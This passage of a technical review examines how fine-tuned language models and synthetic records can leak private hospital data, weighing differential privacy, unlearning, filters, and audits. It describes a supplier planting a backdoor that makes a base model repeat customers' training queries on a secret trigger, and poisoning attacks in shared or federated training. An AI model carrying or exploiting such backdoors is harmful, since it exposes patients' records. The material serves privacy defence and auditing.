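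All these figures apply to a single record, but a patient may have many. If the procedure guarantees ε = 1 for each note and Vashkevar has 20 notes, the guarantee for all 20 together is only ε = 20. The factor e^ε grows from 2.7 to about 485 million, and the limit on membership inference becomes useless at any realistic false-positive rate. Che and colleagues show that for counterfactual memorisation the worst case is milder than this multiplication implies, but with 20 notes the difference is negligible.

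To guarantee ε = 1 for the patient, the hospital could require ε = 0.05 for each note, or make the patient the unit of privacy by combining all her notes into one gradient and clipping it once. Either option increases the noise relative to what the model can learn. With about 14 notes per patient, as in the family practices that Ronaghi and colleagues studied, patient-level training would average the noise over about a fourteenth as many contributions. Patient-level training would still not cover a mention of Vashkevar in her sister's notes.

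### Measured leakage under differential privacy

The guarantee is a worst case, so researchers also attack privately trained models to see what leaks in practice. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, did this mainly with Pythia 1B. Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, they tested training only the last layer and prefix tuning, a prompt-based method. Some of the fine-tuning texts resembled the model's pretraining data (books, computer code and Enron emails), and others did not (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia). Their strongest membership attack compares the target with a second model that the attacker has fine-tuned in the same way on similar data. These are its average AUCs:

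| Method | Unfamiliar text: no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Familiar text: no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

DP lowered the attack's AUC in every case, but at ε = 8 the attack still worked well in several. LoRA performed most consistently. On computer code at ε = 8, for example, LoRA and full fine-tuning predicted held-out text equally well, but the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. Text similar to the pretraining data tended to leak more, even when the model had not seen those particular documents in pretraining. Hospital notes may therefore leak less, because they rarely appear on the public web, but this advantage would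 disappear if the base model had already been trained on another hospital's notes.

Marek and colleagues conclude that effective protection needs a very strict guarantee, such as ε below 0.1, but their results at ε = 0.1 support this only weakly. If the limit above is applied at every false-positive rate, a fair membership test can reach an AUC of at most about 0.55, yet their table contains values as high as 0.75. Part of the signal must therefore come from something other than the influence of individual records, perhaps from differences between the two sets of texts or from what the attacker's second model was trained on. When the researchers compared against the public base model instead, the average AUC at ε = 0.1 was 0.51. At ε = 8 it was 0.51 for unfamiliar text and 0.55 for familiar text, so an outsider without similar private data would have learned very little.

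### A proof without differential privacy

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, February 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. The developers fine-tune two models on separate halves of the records and combine their predictions at every token. For each model, the method keeps the fine-tuned scores of only the ten tokens that fine-tuning promoted most and resets the rest to the base model's scores. It then takes the lower of the two models' scores for each token. If only one model has memorised the name "Vashkevar", the name gets the other model's lower score.

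The proof concerns a single next token. It compares the combined system with a model that never trained on the record in question, such as the one trained on the other half:

p(combined) / p(comparison) ≤ R × e^k

The software can compute k for each prompt, and for 99% of the prompts tested it was at most 0.004, which allows an increase of 0.4%. Over a long passage, the allowed increases multiply. R compares the geometric means of the two systems' probabilities over all possible tokens. The theorem doesn't limit R, and the researchers only expect it to be small for most prompts. The result also assumes that each sensitive record, and anything equivalent in meaning, appears in only one half of the data. A hospital would have to split its data by patient and find any text that two patients' notes share.

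The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 50 epochs to encourage memorisation. An unprotected model revealed 73% of the ten-digit ID numbers linked to invented names, and the combined system revealed fewer than 0.1%. When an attacker supplied the true beginning of a mathematical abstract from the training data, the unprotected model predicted 84% of the next tokens correctly and the combined system 46%. The share was 38% on unseen abstracts, so some memorisation probably remained. Accuracy on ordinary held-out text did not fall, but the system has to run three models for every token. Anyone who obtains the weights can also bypass the protection by querying the two fine-tuned models separately.

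### Unlearning and preference training

Developers can also try to suppress memorised content in a model that has already been trained. Unlearning trains the model further to make it less likely to produce chosen content. Preference training uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the better one, such as a passage with the names masked rather than the same passage with the names intact.

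Szep and colleagues compared both with DP and with a regularisation method that suppresses names during fine-tuning. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 1B on the Munich discharge summaries, when the attacker has the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter. "Correct names" counts correct completions, including repeats. "Any names" counts the different names in the model's outputs that occur anywhere in the dataset.

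| Training | Task score | Correct names, one attempt | Correct names, 32 samples | Any names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.523 | 25 | 815 | 3,974 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 91 | 849 | 4,453 |
| DP, ε = 6 | 0.699 | 30 | 1,109 | 1,589 |
| Unlearning | 0.673 | 31 | 752 | 3,593 |
| Regularisation | 0.677 | 6,841 | not reported | 6,601 |
| Preference training | 0.708 | 31 | 733 | 2,860 |

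DP cut the last measure by 64%, which the researchers highlight as "over 60%". That figure overstates the benefit of DP. The private model produced far fewer names than the base model, which had never trained on the summaries, so DP must have done more than prevent new memorisation. The researchers noticed that private models sometimes repeated themselves, which would reduce the number of different names. The 64% also comes from a single run. Averaged over several runs, the count fell by 36%, from 3,640 to 2,318. When the attacker sampled 32 times, DP gave no benefit.

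The apparent drop in correct names from 91 to about 30 is no better evidence, because 91 was the outlier among the ordinary fine-tuning runs. Regularisation clearly increased memorisation, since the model completed far more names correctly than after ordinary fine-tuning.

Szep and colleagues describe differential privacy (DP) as unstable to train, with results that vary substantially between runs. Yet in their repeated runs its task score varied least (a standard deviation of 0.002), and they call it the most stable approach there. The difficulty may be in finding settings that work, since they report that DP often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training.

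Preference training worked best on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Given one attempt, the model completed 3 names correctly, down from 48, while its task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. With DP, it completed 50. The untuned base model had completed 83, so preference training also suppressed names that the model could otherwise guess. It seems to have taught the model to withhold names rather than removed particular memories. On the 1-billion-parameter model, combining preference training with DP did not help against repeated sampling, which produced 1,098 correct names.

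The unlearning result is weak evidence about whether one known patient's data can be deleted, because the researchers unlearned one set of names and tested another. All these tests also check only for names, so a model that hid Vashkevar's name but described her drinking problem would pass. Someone with the weights may be able to undo the suppression. Che and colleagues cite work in which models certified as having unlearned a text reproduced it after light fine-tuning on loosely related public data.

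### Filters and limits on access

An output filter compares each response with the private records and blocks close matches. It leaves the weights unchanged and can stop long verbatim copies, but it misses paraphrases. A stricter filter would also block the standard phrases that the hospital wants the model to use. The filter also needs a searchable copy of the records, which the hospital must protect.

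The owner can also make repeated attempts expensive. Liu and colleagues show that an attacker's chances depend on the sampling settings as well as the model. If a service lets users choose how many of the likeliest tokens to sample from and how evenly, the chance of producing a secret in one attempt can approach

1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₙ

where r is the rank of each correct token among the model's predictions. Suppose that the three pieces of "Vashkevar" rank 20th, 3rd and 1st. The limit is then 1 in 60, even if ordinary sampling would produce the name only once in 10,000 attempts. A real attacker would not know the ranks, so this is a worst case. Fixing the sampling settings, withholding token probabilities and capping the number of requests would all make such an attack harder, but only while the weights stay on the owner's servers.

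## Leaks that depend on who else trains or supplies the model

The protections above assume that the organisation controls the whole training process. But a hospital downloads its base model from another company, may pool its records with other hospitals, and may pass the finished model to a partner who trains it further. Any of these parties can increase leakage, and the partner can do so by accident.

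### A tampered base model

A company that publishes a base model does not normally see the records its customers train it on. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier could recover much of this data. The supplier must control the model's training before release and later be able to send prompts to the customer's finished model, but it does not need that model's weights or token probabilities.

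Before releasing the model, the supplier gives it a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, by training it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. At first the model can repeat only the supplier's queries. The backdoor survives when the customer fine-tunes the model on new queries, and the secret instruction then makes it repeat those instead. The tampered models did as well as untampered ones on standard tests, so a customer would have no reason to be suspicious.

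The researchers tested four open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In their headline result, 76.3% of the training queries (about 3,800) appeared word for word somewhere in the model's outputs. This figure doesn't count the answers, but the queries can be more sensitive. If a hospital's model turns discharge notes into follow-up plans, for example, each query is a discharge note.

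The 76.3% figure is also not the share of outputs that were genuine. The researchers sampled 2,000 outputs for each of up to 300 likely opening words, or up to 600,000 in total. Even when they supplied opening words that really occurred in the data, an average output matched a training query for only about 20% to 50% of its length. They reached their highest figure, 94.9%, by assuming that the attacker knows every opening word and how many queries begin with it, and by sampling about a million outputs.

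Some of these queries would have leaked without the tampering. An untampered Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on the same general instructions, revealed 9.1% of the queries when given the same request, compared with 39.6% for the tampered version. The attack also worked on finance questions. The paper also reports a test on mathematics problems, but the results match the finance results in every digit, which suggests a copying error. None of the tests used documents as long as a patient's notes.

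The most effective defence is to compute the loss on the answers alone. For Qwen2.5 7B, this cut the average match from 29.8% to 5.2%, and the researchers consider extraction infeasible at that level. Some popular training software includes the queries in the loss by default, so a hospital should check the setting. The defence cannot be used in continued pretraining.

The attack worked about as well when the customer used LoRA, compressed the finished model or added safety training, and it worked better with longer fine-tuning. Customers can test a model for the attack by asking it to repeat its training queries, but the supplier can avoid detection by choosing a meaningless phrase as the secret instruction.

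Differential privacy (DP) nearly eliminated the extraction but also made the model much less accurate. At ε = 8, the average match for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50.9% to 1.0%, while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 14.0% to 2.2%. At ε = 100, which gives almost no formal privacy guarantee, the match was still only 1.3% and the accuracy 4.6%. The models trained with DP had probably learned very little, so these results are weak evidence of how much well-tuned DP would harm performance. A trustworthy supplier remains the main safeguard, since no test can yet certify that a model is clean.

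### Contributions that expose other people's records

An attacker who can add records to the training data may be able to make someone else's record easier to extract. This is a form of data poisoning. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who knows the words around a secret, such as "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number itself. The attacker's records make the model treat other numbers as unlikely in that position, so the true number, which the model learns from the victim's record, stands out.

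The researchers planted 100 invented secrets in the training data of nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a secret as exposed if the model gave it a probability above 0.10, the level at which ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing it. Ordinary training exposed 0% to 15% of the secrets. The share rose to 92% to 100% when an attacker could only contribute data, and to 100% for every model when the attacker could also change the training procedure.

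In federated training, several organisations train copies of a model on their own records and send only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. Hospitals can use this method to train a model together without sharing any notes. In an experiment with one malicious participant among ten, the final model exposed 97% to 100% of the secrets held by the others, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

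These conditions favour the attacker. The models trained for 20 epochs, and the attacker contributed about 100 records for each secret. In the paper's formal description, the wrong numbers also come from those close to the true one, and an attacker who doesn't know the secret could not choose them that way. The paper's worked example uses random numbers instead.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, gave the attacker much less knowledge and access. Their attacker contributes a few examples to a dataset collected from many users, knows only the dataset's general subject, and later sees only the text the finished model generates. The contributed examples make the model more likely to respond to a topic with a question from its training data. The attacker collects whatever questions the model produces and cannot choose a victim.

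When 50 poisoned examples were added to about 5,000 ordinary ones, Qwen2.5 14B reproduced 8.84% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%. For Llama 3.1 8B on a different dataset, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The attack took about 40,000 outputs. These rates include questions reproduced with small differences in wording, so a copied question might contain a wrong figure. The datasets contained mathematics and coding problems, and it is not yet known whether patient notes would leak at similar rates.

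Screening the contributions is not a reliable defence. The best filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried missed most of the poisoned examples, which look like ordinary questions and answers. In federated training, the server can instead look for unusual updates. Al Mamun and colleagues tested four such defences on GPT-2 Small. Two failed to remove the attacker, and a third removed the attacker but also several honest participants. The fourth, AlignIns, which compares the direction of each update with that of the others, removed only the attacker. An attacker who knew about AlignIns might be able to evade it.

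### The claim to get past differential privacy

Al Mamun and colleagues found that DP stopped their poisoned model from writing out the secret, but they also claim to have found a way around this protection. In this version of the attack, the attacker can see the model's loss on any text. The attacker compares many candidate numbers and looks for one whose loss is much lower than that of similar numbers. The researchers tested this on one secret in GPT-2 Small:

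| ε | Loss on held-out text | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | 51–100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 51–100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 6–50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 2–5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 1 |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 1 |

The true number ranked first only in runs where ε was infinite, which means the software added so little noise that there was no privacy guarantee to break. The results still show that adding a little noise is not enough, and that calling a training run "DP" is meaningless unless its ε is also reported.

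At ε = 10, the true number ranked in the top 100, but its score was 0.67 standard deviations below the average of the other candidates. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at least 31% of the candidates must then have scored higher, so the list can have held at most about 320 numbers. A real attacker would have to search far more of the billion possible nine-digit numbers.

The researchers argue that DP limits the influence of each record on the weights but not the shape of the loss around a secret. However, the loss is calculated from the weights, so the guarantee covers it too. It also holds whatever the other records contain, including poisoned ones. For a random nine-digit number that appears in one record, ε = 10 limits the chance of ranking it first among all billion possibilities to

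e¹⁰ × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 45,000

leaving δ aside. The guarantee does depend on the training software working as intended, so it offers no protection against an attacker who can switch off the noise. It is also weak for secrets with few possible values, such as a diagnosis, and for patients with many records.

### Later training on harmless data

A model can also come to leak more private data after its owner has finished training it. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three chat models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal contact details. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people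 from the Enron emails, which the models had probably seen in pretraining. They excluded addresses that follow a standard pattern, such as first name and surname.

| Model | Correct addresses before | Correct addresses after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 |

The training seems to have made the models better at retrieving facts they already stored, including private ones. The models never produced any of the 100 invented addresses that the researchers used as a control, so they had not simply become better at guessing. They also did not refuse much less often, since DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate stayed the same.

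The size of the effect is less certain. For each model, the researchers reported the saved version with the highest recall, which exaggerates the typical increase. A model may also have been trained on many copies of the Enron emails, whereas a hospital's notes might appear only in the hospital's fine-tuning data.

*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hospital's situation, because the researchers themselves taught the models the private facts. They trained six models of up to 4 billion parameters on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, then on Wikipedia text, after which the models recalled fewer of the addresses. The attacker has the released weights but none of the original pairs. By fine-tuning a model on a selection of its own guesses, the attacker could recover 6 to 21 more of the 100 target addresses.

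In one comparison, the same LoRA matrices raised recovery of the target addresses from 42% to 63% in a model that had learned them, but did not raise it in a matched model that had never seen them. This is good evidence that the addresses came from the earlier training. The attack was much weaker when no pattern connected the names to the answers, and many patients' phone numbers and diagnoses have no such connection to their names. It was also weaker after the researchers used unlearning to suppress the pairs. The paper warns about "routine model customization", but the experiment tests a deliberate attack, so the reinforcement learning study is better evidence of accidental exposure.

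### How much of a book comes back

The largest reported leaks from later fine-tuning are of published books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by the researchers' measure, and the longest unbroken copied passage was more than 460 words.

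The researchers calculated the percentage by generating 100 outputs for each passage and marking every run of at least five words that matched the book. When they fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami and tested other authors, the marked runs covered an average of 48.5% of a book. But 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, which is roughly 3% of an average book. The share in long runs was far higher for some books. For GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

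A. Feder Cooper argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the headline percentages are invalid. Researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches often occur by chance. The prompts were also summaries about half as long as the original passages, with the same names and order of events. A capable model could rebuild many short phrases from such a summary without having memorised the book.

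One of the book study's experiments supports this objection. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories, which should reveal little about real novels. Its score on *The Handmaid's Tale* still rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, although the longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Cooper recommends repeating the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. The study's current version adds comparisons with unrelated books, but these comparisons cannot show how much a summary of the right book reveals.

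Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model learned earlier, but disputes how much. Neither paper measures memorisation of the fine-tuning data.

### Passing on a model trained on private records

If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes and gives it to someone else, the recipient might train it further on harmless medical questions. This could make some patients' records easier to extract, even if the recipient has never seen them. An audit before release would not detect this, because it tests only the version that the hospital hands over.

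Further training can also reduce leakage. In Wang and Asokan's experiments, a diffusion model revealed fewer email addresses after general instruction training. No study described here has measured the effect of further training on a model trained on patient notes, so the hospital would have to test its own. It could fine-tune a copy on harmless data, preferably with both supervised and reinforcement learning, and then repeat the extraction tests on patients whose notes were in the original training data and patients whose notes were held out. A good result would apply only to the kinds of further training that the hospital tried.

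Keeping the weights private helps only if the hospital also controls who can fine-tune the model. The book researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through services that OpenAI and Google sell, without ever having the weights. A hospital could share its model more safely by letting partners prompt it but not fine-tune it.

If partners need the weights, DP is the only protection covered so far whose guarantee still applies after they change the model, provided they don't use the original records again. A hospital that discovers a leak after release cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

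## What synthetic text reveals about the records behind it

A hospital that keeps its fine-tuned model private may still release synthetic notes. How much these notes reveal depends on how the hospital made them, because some methods carry far more of each record into the output than others.

### Three ways to produce synthetic records

The safest way to generate synthetic records is to describe their format to a language model and ask for examples, without showing it any real ones. A prompt might ask for "a discharge note with age, complaint, medication and living situation". The output can disclose only what was in the hospital's description or the model's earlier training data, such as text from the web. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantoms and Disclosures* that such records may be good enough for testing whether software can load them. They are less useful to a researcher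 studying how treatments relate to outcomes, because nothing in them reflects the hospital's own patients.

Another method is to put a real record in the prompt and ask the model to rewrite it. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the model can copy from the whole record, and only its instructions keep it from repeating names. Each rewritten note is also based on one patient's record. A faithful rewrite of Ottoline Vashkevar's note would keep the fact that she takes medication for alcohol dependence, because the rewrite is meant to preserve such facts.

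The hospital can also fine-tune a generator on its records and sample from it with a general prompt such as "Write a discharge note". Vashkevar's note then affects the output only through the weights, where its influence mixes with that of thousands of other notes. Her details appear in the synthetic text only if the model has memorised them and sampling happens to produce them. Training with differential privacy can further limit her note's influence.

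### What an attacker loses without the model

Anyone with the generator and its prompt can produce as much synthetic text as they like. As Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues point out in *The Canary's Echo* (2025), access to the model is therefore strictly more powerful than access to a released dataset. Someone with only the dataset cannot choose how a note begins, look up the probability the model assigns to a name or generate more samples.

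Losing control of the opening makes a large difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the generator writes "Vashkevar" once in 10,000 attempts after "Patient: Ottoline", and that one synthetic note in 100,000 begins with those two words. The chance that a given synthetic note contains the full name is

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1 billion

A release of 100,000 notes would then have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. An attacker who could type the opening would have a 95% chance of seeing the surname within about 30,000 attempts.

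However, the hospital cannot limit how people query a dataset they have already downloaded. Those people can also look for faint traces spread across all the notes, instead of a name in a single note.

### Detecting a record from the text alone

Meeus and colleagues tested whether such traces show which records a generator was trained on. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on two public datasets, 43,296 film review excerpts and 120,000 news articles, and sampled as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. They prepared 1,000 canaries and added several copies of about half of them to the training data. The attacker has a canary, sees only the synthetic text and must decide whether the canary was in the training data.

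Their best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. It estimates the chance that word b follows word a as

P(b | a) = (number of times "a b" occurs + 1) / (number of times a occurs + V)

where V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. Multiplying these values along the canary gives the canary's probability. The attack divides this by the average probability from four comparison generators, two of which had the canary in their training data. A high result suggests that the canary was in the target's training data too.

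With 12 copies of each canary, the headline AUCs are 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news. In the detailed results, the AUCs are slightly higher for canaries taken from real reviews and articles, at 0.74 and 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 10% of those review canaries and 5% of those news canaries. An attack on the generator itself, also with 12 copies, had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.999.

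The researchers then measured this gap by varying the number of copies of a canary. The attack on synthetic text needed 16 copies to do about as well as the attack on the model did with two. At low false-positive rates, the synthetic-text attack with 16 copies only matched the model attack with one copy. Even these results assume an attacker who has the rest of the private data, the training settings and the prompt, which are all needed to train the comparison generators.

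The synthetic text contained little of the canaries' wording. In a test with 16 copies, an average of 29.6 word pairs from a 50-word canary appeared in the synthetic film reviews when the canary was in the training data, compared with 28.0 when it was not. Sequences of eight words almost never appeared in either case. The canary that the attack identified most confidently contained the odd phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice, and its longest match with any synthetic review was 52 of its 296 characters. If used against a hospital, this attack would reveal that a note was in the training data, but it would not reveal what the note said.

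### Why strange records leave fewer traces

Models readily memorise strange text, just as they memorise rare surnames. Meeus and colleagues measured strangeness by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 250, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 250 equally likely tokens. With four copies of each canary, the attack on the model improved steadily as perplexity rose. With 16 copies, the attack on synthetic text improved at first, but then fell to chance as the canaries approached random words.

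The generator may have memorised how a string of gibberish continues, but it can only produce the rest after producing the opening. When prompted for a film review, it generates words that commonly begin film reviews, so it almost never starts the gibberish. In the calculation above, the probability of the opening is therefore close to zero, even though the probability of the ending given the opening is high.

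A record with a familiar opening and an odd ending should therefore leak more. The generator often writes such an opening anyway, and may then slip into the memorised ending. To test this, the researchers kept the canaries' overall perplexity at 31, used 16 copies of each and varied how many words at the start came from a real text. These are the AUCs of the attack on synthetic text:

| Real words at the start | Film reviews | News |
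|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.68 |

A mixed canary has the highest AUC in each column, but its lead of about 0.02 is smaller than the margin of error on each AUC, which is about 0.03 with around 500 canaries in each group. Mixed canaries also did not perform best on either dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%. The explanation is still plausible, and it is a concern for hospitals because discharge notes have standard headings followed by details specific to one patient.

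### Stronger attacks on synthetic text

Counting word pairs misses subtler traces of the training records. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on Enron emails and ten copies each of 3,000 canaries, then sampled 100,000 synthetic emails from it. They fine-tuned a new model on the synthetic emails and attacked that model, so that slight shifts across thousands of texts could add up in its weights.

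This attack was much stronger than counting word pairs. When the researchers supplied the first 50 tokens of a canary, the new model sometimes produced the next ten, exactly or with a few errors. It did so more often for canaries from the generator's training data than for unused ones. An attacker can therefore reconstruct some training text without access to the generator. Attacks on the generator worked far better, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude that withholding it gives significant protection. The paper's pseudocode also adds the canaries to the new model's training data, which would invalidate the test, but its text describes training on the synthetic emails alone.

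Canaries made up 6.4% of that training data, so they were repeated far more than most private records would be. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) used natural records and included each one only once. For unusual records and generators without differential privacy, the best attacks had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 and found 34% to 61% of the training records at a false-positive rate below 5%. Synthetic text can therefore reveal that a record was in the training data even if it appeared there only once. However, the researchers tried 32 ways of scoring a record, and a real attacker would not know in advance which would work best.

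Without differential privacy, randomly chosen records were about as easy to detect as unusual ones. The records most exposed by one generator were not the ones most exposed by another, and none of the attributes Sun and colleagues examined predicted a record's risk. A hospital therefore cannot make a release safe just by removing the patients who look unusual, and has to audit each release.

### Matches that would have appeared anyway

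A hospital can audit its synthetic notes without canaries by searching them for details from the real ones. Amin and colleagues divide what such a search can find into three classes:

- Disclosure of personally identifiable information (PII) means that an identifying string, such as a phone number, is rare in the real records and appears in the synthetic text.
- Regurgitation means that a rare sequence of words reappears. In their experiments, the sequences had 11 to 20 words.
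- Semantic reconstruction means that a synthetic record has the same meaning as a real one, and few other real records share that meaning.

Some of these matches are coincidences, which Amin and colleagues call phantom disclosures. To estimate how many there are, they assign each record by coin toss to the training data or a held-out group, then search the synthetic text for details from both.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on about half of 55,940 invented financial documents and generated 100,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic documents contained 763 identifying strings that each belonged to a single source document, 492 from the training data and 271 from the held-out group. To estimate the leaks, an auditor has to scale the held-out count to the size of the training group before subtracting it:

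excess = training matches − held-out matches × (training records / held-out records)

The coin tosses made the two groups nearly equal in size, so the ratio is close to 1:

492 − 271 × 1 = 221

Training on the documents therefore explains about 221 of the 492 training matches, or 45%. The margin of error is at least 54 matches, and probably larger because one document can supply several matches.

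Amin and colleagues describe the 271 held-out matches, just over 35% of the 763 total, as phantoms. Their comparison implies a higher share. If 271 strings from the held-out half appeared by coincidence, about as many from the training half must have done so too, and coincidence would account for around 542 matches, or 71%.

Scaling is essential when the groups differ in size. Suppose a hospital trains on 9,000 patients, holds out 1,000, and finds 492 training matches and 30 held-out ones. At the held-out rate, we would expect 270 coincidences among the 9,000 training patients, so the excess is 222. Subtracting the unscaled 30 would overstate the excess as 462. The margin of error is about twice as large as before because the estimate depends on so few held-out matches.

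### Leaks from rewritten records

Amin and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite real records without repeating exact sentences or including PII. The rewritten LinkedIn job advertisements still contained 121 unique identifying strings, 116 from the records the model had rewritten and 5 from the held-out group, so nearly all were real leaks. For the financial documents, the counts were 17 from the rewritten records and 14 from the held-out group, which is not clear evidence of a leak.

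Counts of copied word sequences should be interpreted with more caution, because one copied 20-word passage contains 55 overlapping sequences of 11 to 20 words. Rewritten *New York Times* comments shared 1,358 rare sequences with the source comments and 10 with held-out ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the sequences probably came from a few comments.

The rewritten records often kept the meaning of the originals. The researchers took the most distinctive 5% of records and measured how close each was in meaning to its nearest synthetic record. This separated source records from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.93 for the *New York Times* comments and 0.86 for tweets. They tried both rewriting and fine-tuning on three datasets. The two methods had the same AUCs on two of them (0.53 and 0.52), but on the third the AUC was 0.65 for rewriting and 0.50 for fine-tuning.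 Rewriting can therefore leak much more than fine-tuning, depending on the records.

Similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of leakage for a single pair of records. One printed example of leakage pairs two childcare workers called Richard Hunt who have different birth dates and parents.

### Audits of synthetic clinical notes

*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) reports a simpler check on Term2Note, a system that writes clinical notes from medical terms. The training data contained 122,202 hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. The researchers measured the distance from each synthetic note to the most similar training note, and did the same for 204 real notes held out of training. On average, the synthetic notes were significantly further from the training notes than the held-out notes were. The distances for the version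 without differential privacy overlapped most with those of the held-out notes.

If Term2Note had copied whole notes, many synthetic notes would have been unusually close to a training note, so the result is evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence against smaller leaks. The training notes averaged about 3,360 tokens, so a 20-token sentence about a patient's drinking would make up about 0.6% of an average note and hardly change the distance. Unrealistic notes could also pass the test, since random words would be far from every training note. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary and plan to add canaries.

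An earlier study, *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing*, looked for smaller leaks. Its records were already de-identified, and the researchers also removed the rarest words from the generator's vocabulary. But they were concerned that ordinary words could still identify a patient, as in "the accident was widely reported in the press". They therefore selected 1,000 training sentences containing rare two-word phrases, did the same for three- and five-word phrases, and had the model regenerate the sentences to see how much it had memorised.

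A hospital could combine this focus on rare phrases with the held-out comparison. It would keep some patients out of training, search the synthetic notes for names, dates and rare phrases from both groups, and subtract the scaled held-out count from the training count. Matches on standard phrases would then largely cancel out.

### What a second model inherits

Organisations also use one model's output to train another, which is called distillation. The first model is the teacher and the second, usually smaller, is the student. The student can be trained on text the teacher generates or on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

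Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the teacher, on a million passages of web text. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model of the student's size without the teacher. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the comparison model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. In tests with two other model families, the student also memorised less than half as much as the comparison model.

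The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of these. The student could leak more than those 18, because it had memorised 706 passages in total. Both other models had also memorised 676 of the 706. Those 676 tended to be highly compressible text, which in a hospital would often mean templates.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the training target. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1, even when a small model has no good way to predict it. The student only has to match the teacher's probabilities, which the researchers first flattened with a setting called temperature. At their temperature of 2, the training software takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the teacher gives "Vashkevar" a probability of 99% and spreads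 the remaining 1% evenly over 100 other tokens, the student's target for the name is about 50%. Higher temperatures reduced memorisation further.

In another version, the student learned from text alone. The researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and trained the student on the teacher's continuations. This student's overall memorisation rate was also 0.07%, but it memorised 50 of the 1,955 passages (2.6%) instead of 18. The teacher wrote its continuations in the same way as in the memorisation test, so the opening 100 tokens of all 1,955 passages must have appeared word for word in the student's training text, where any reader could have found them. A hospital with a similar setup would therefore expose much less by releasing the student than by releasing the synthetic text.

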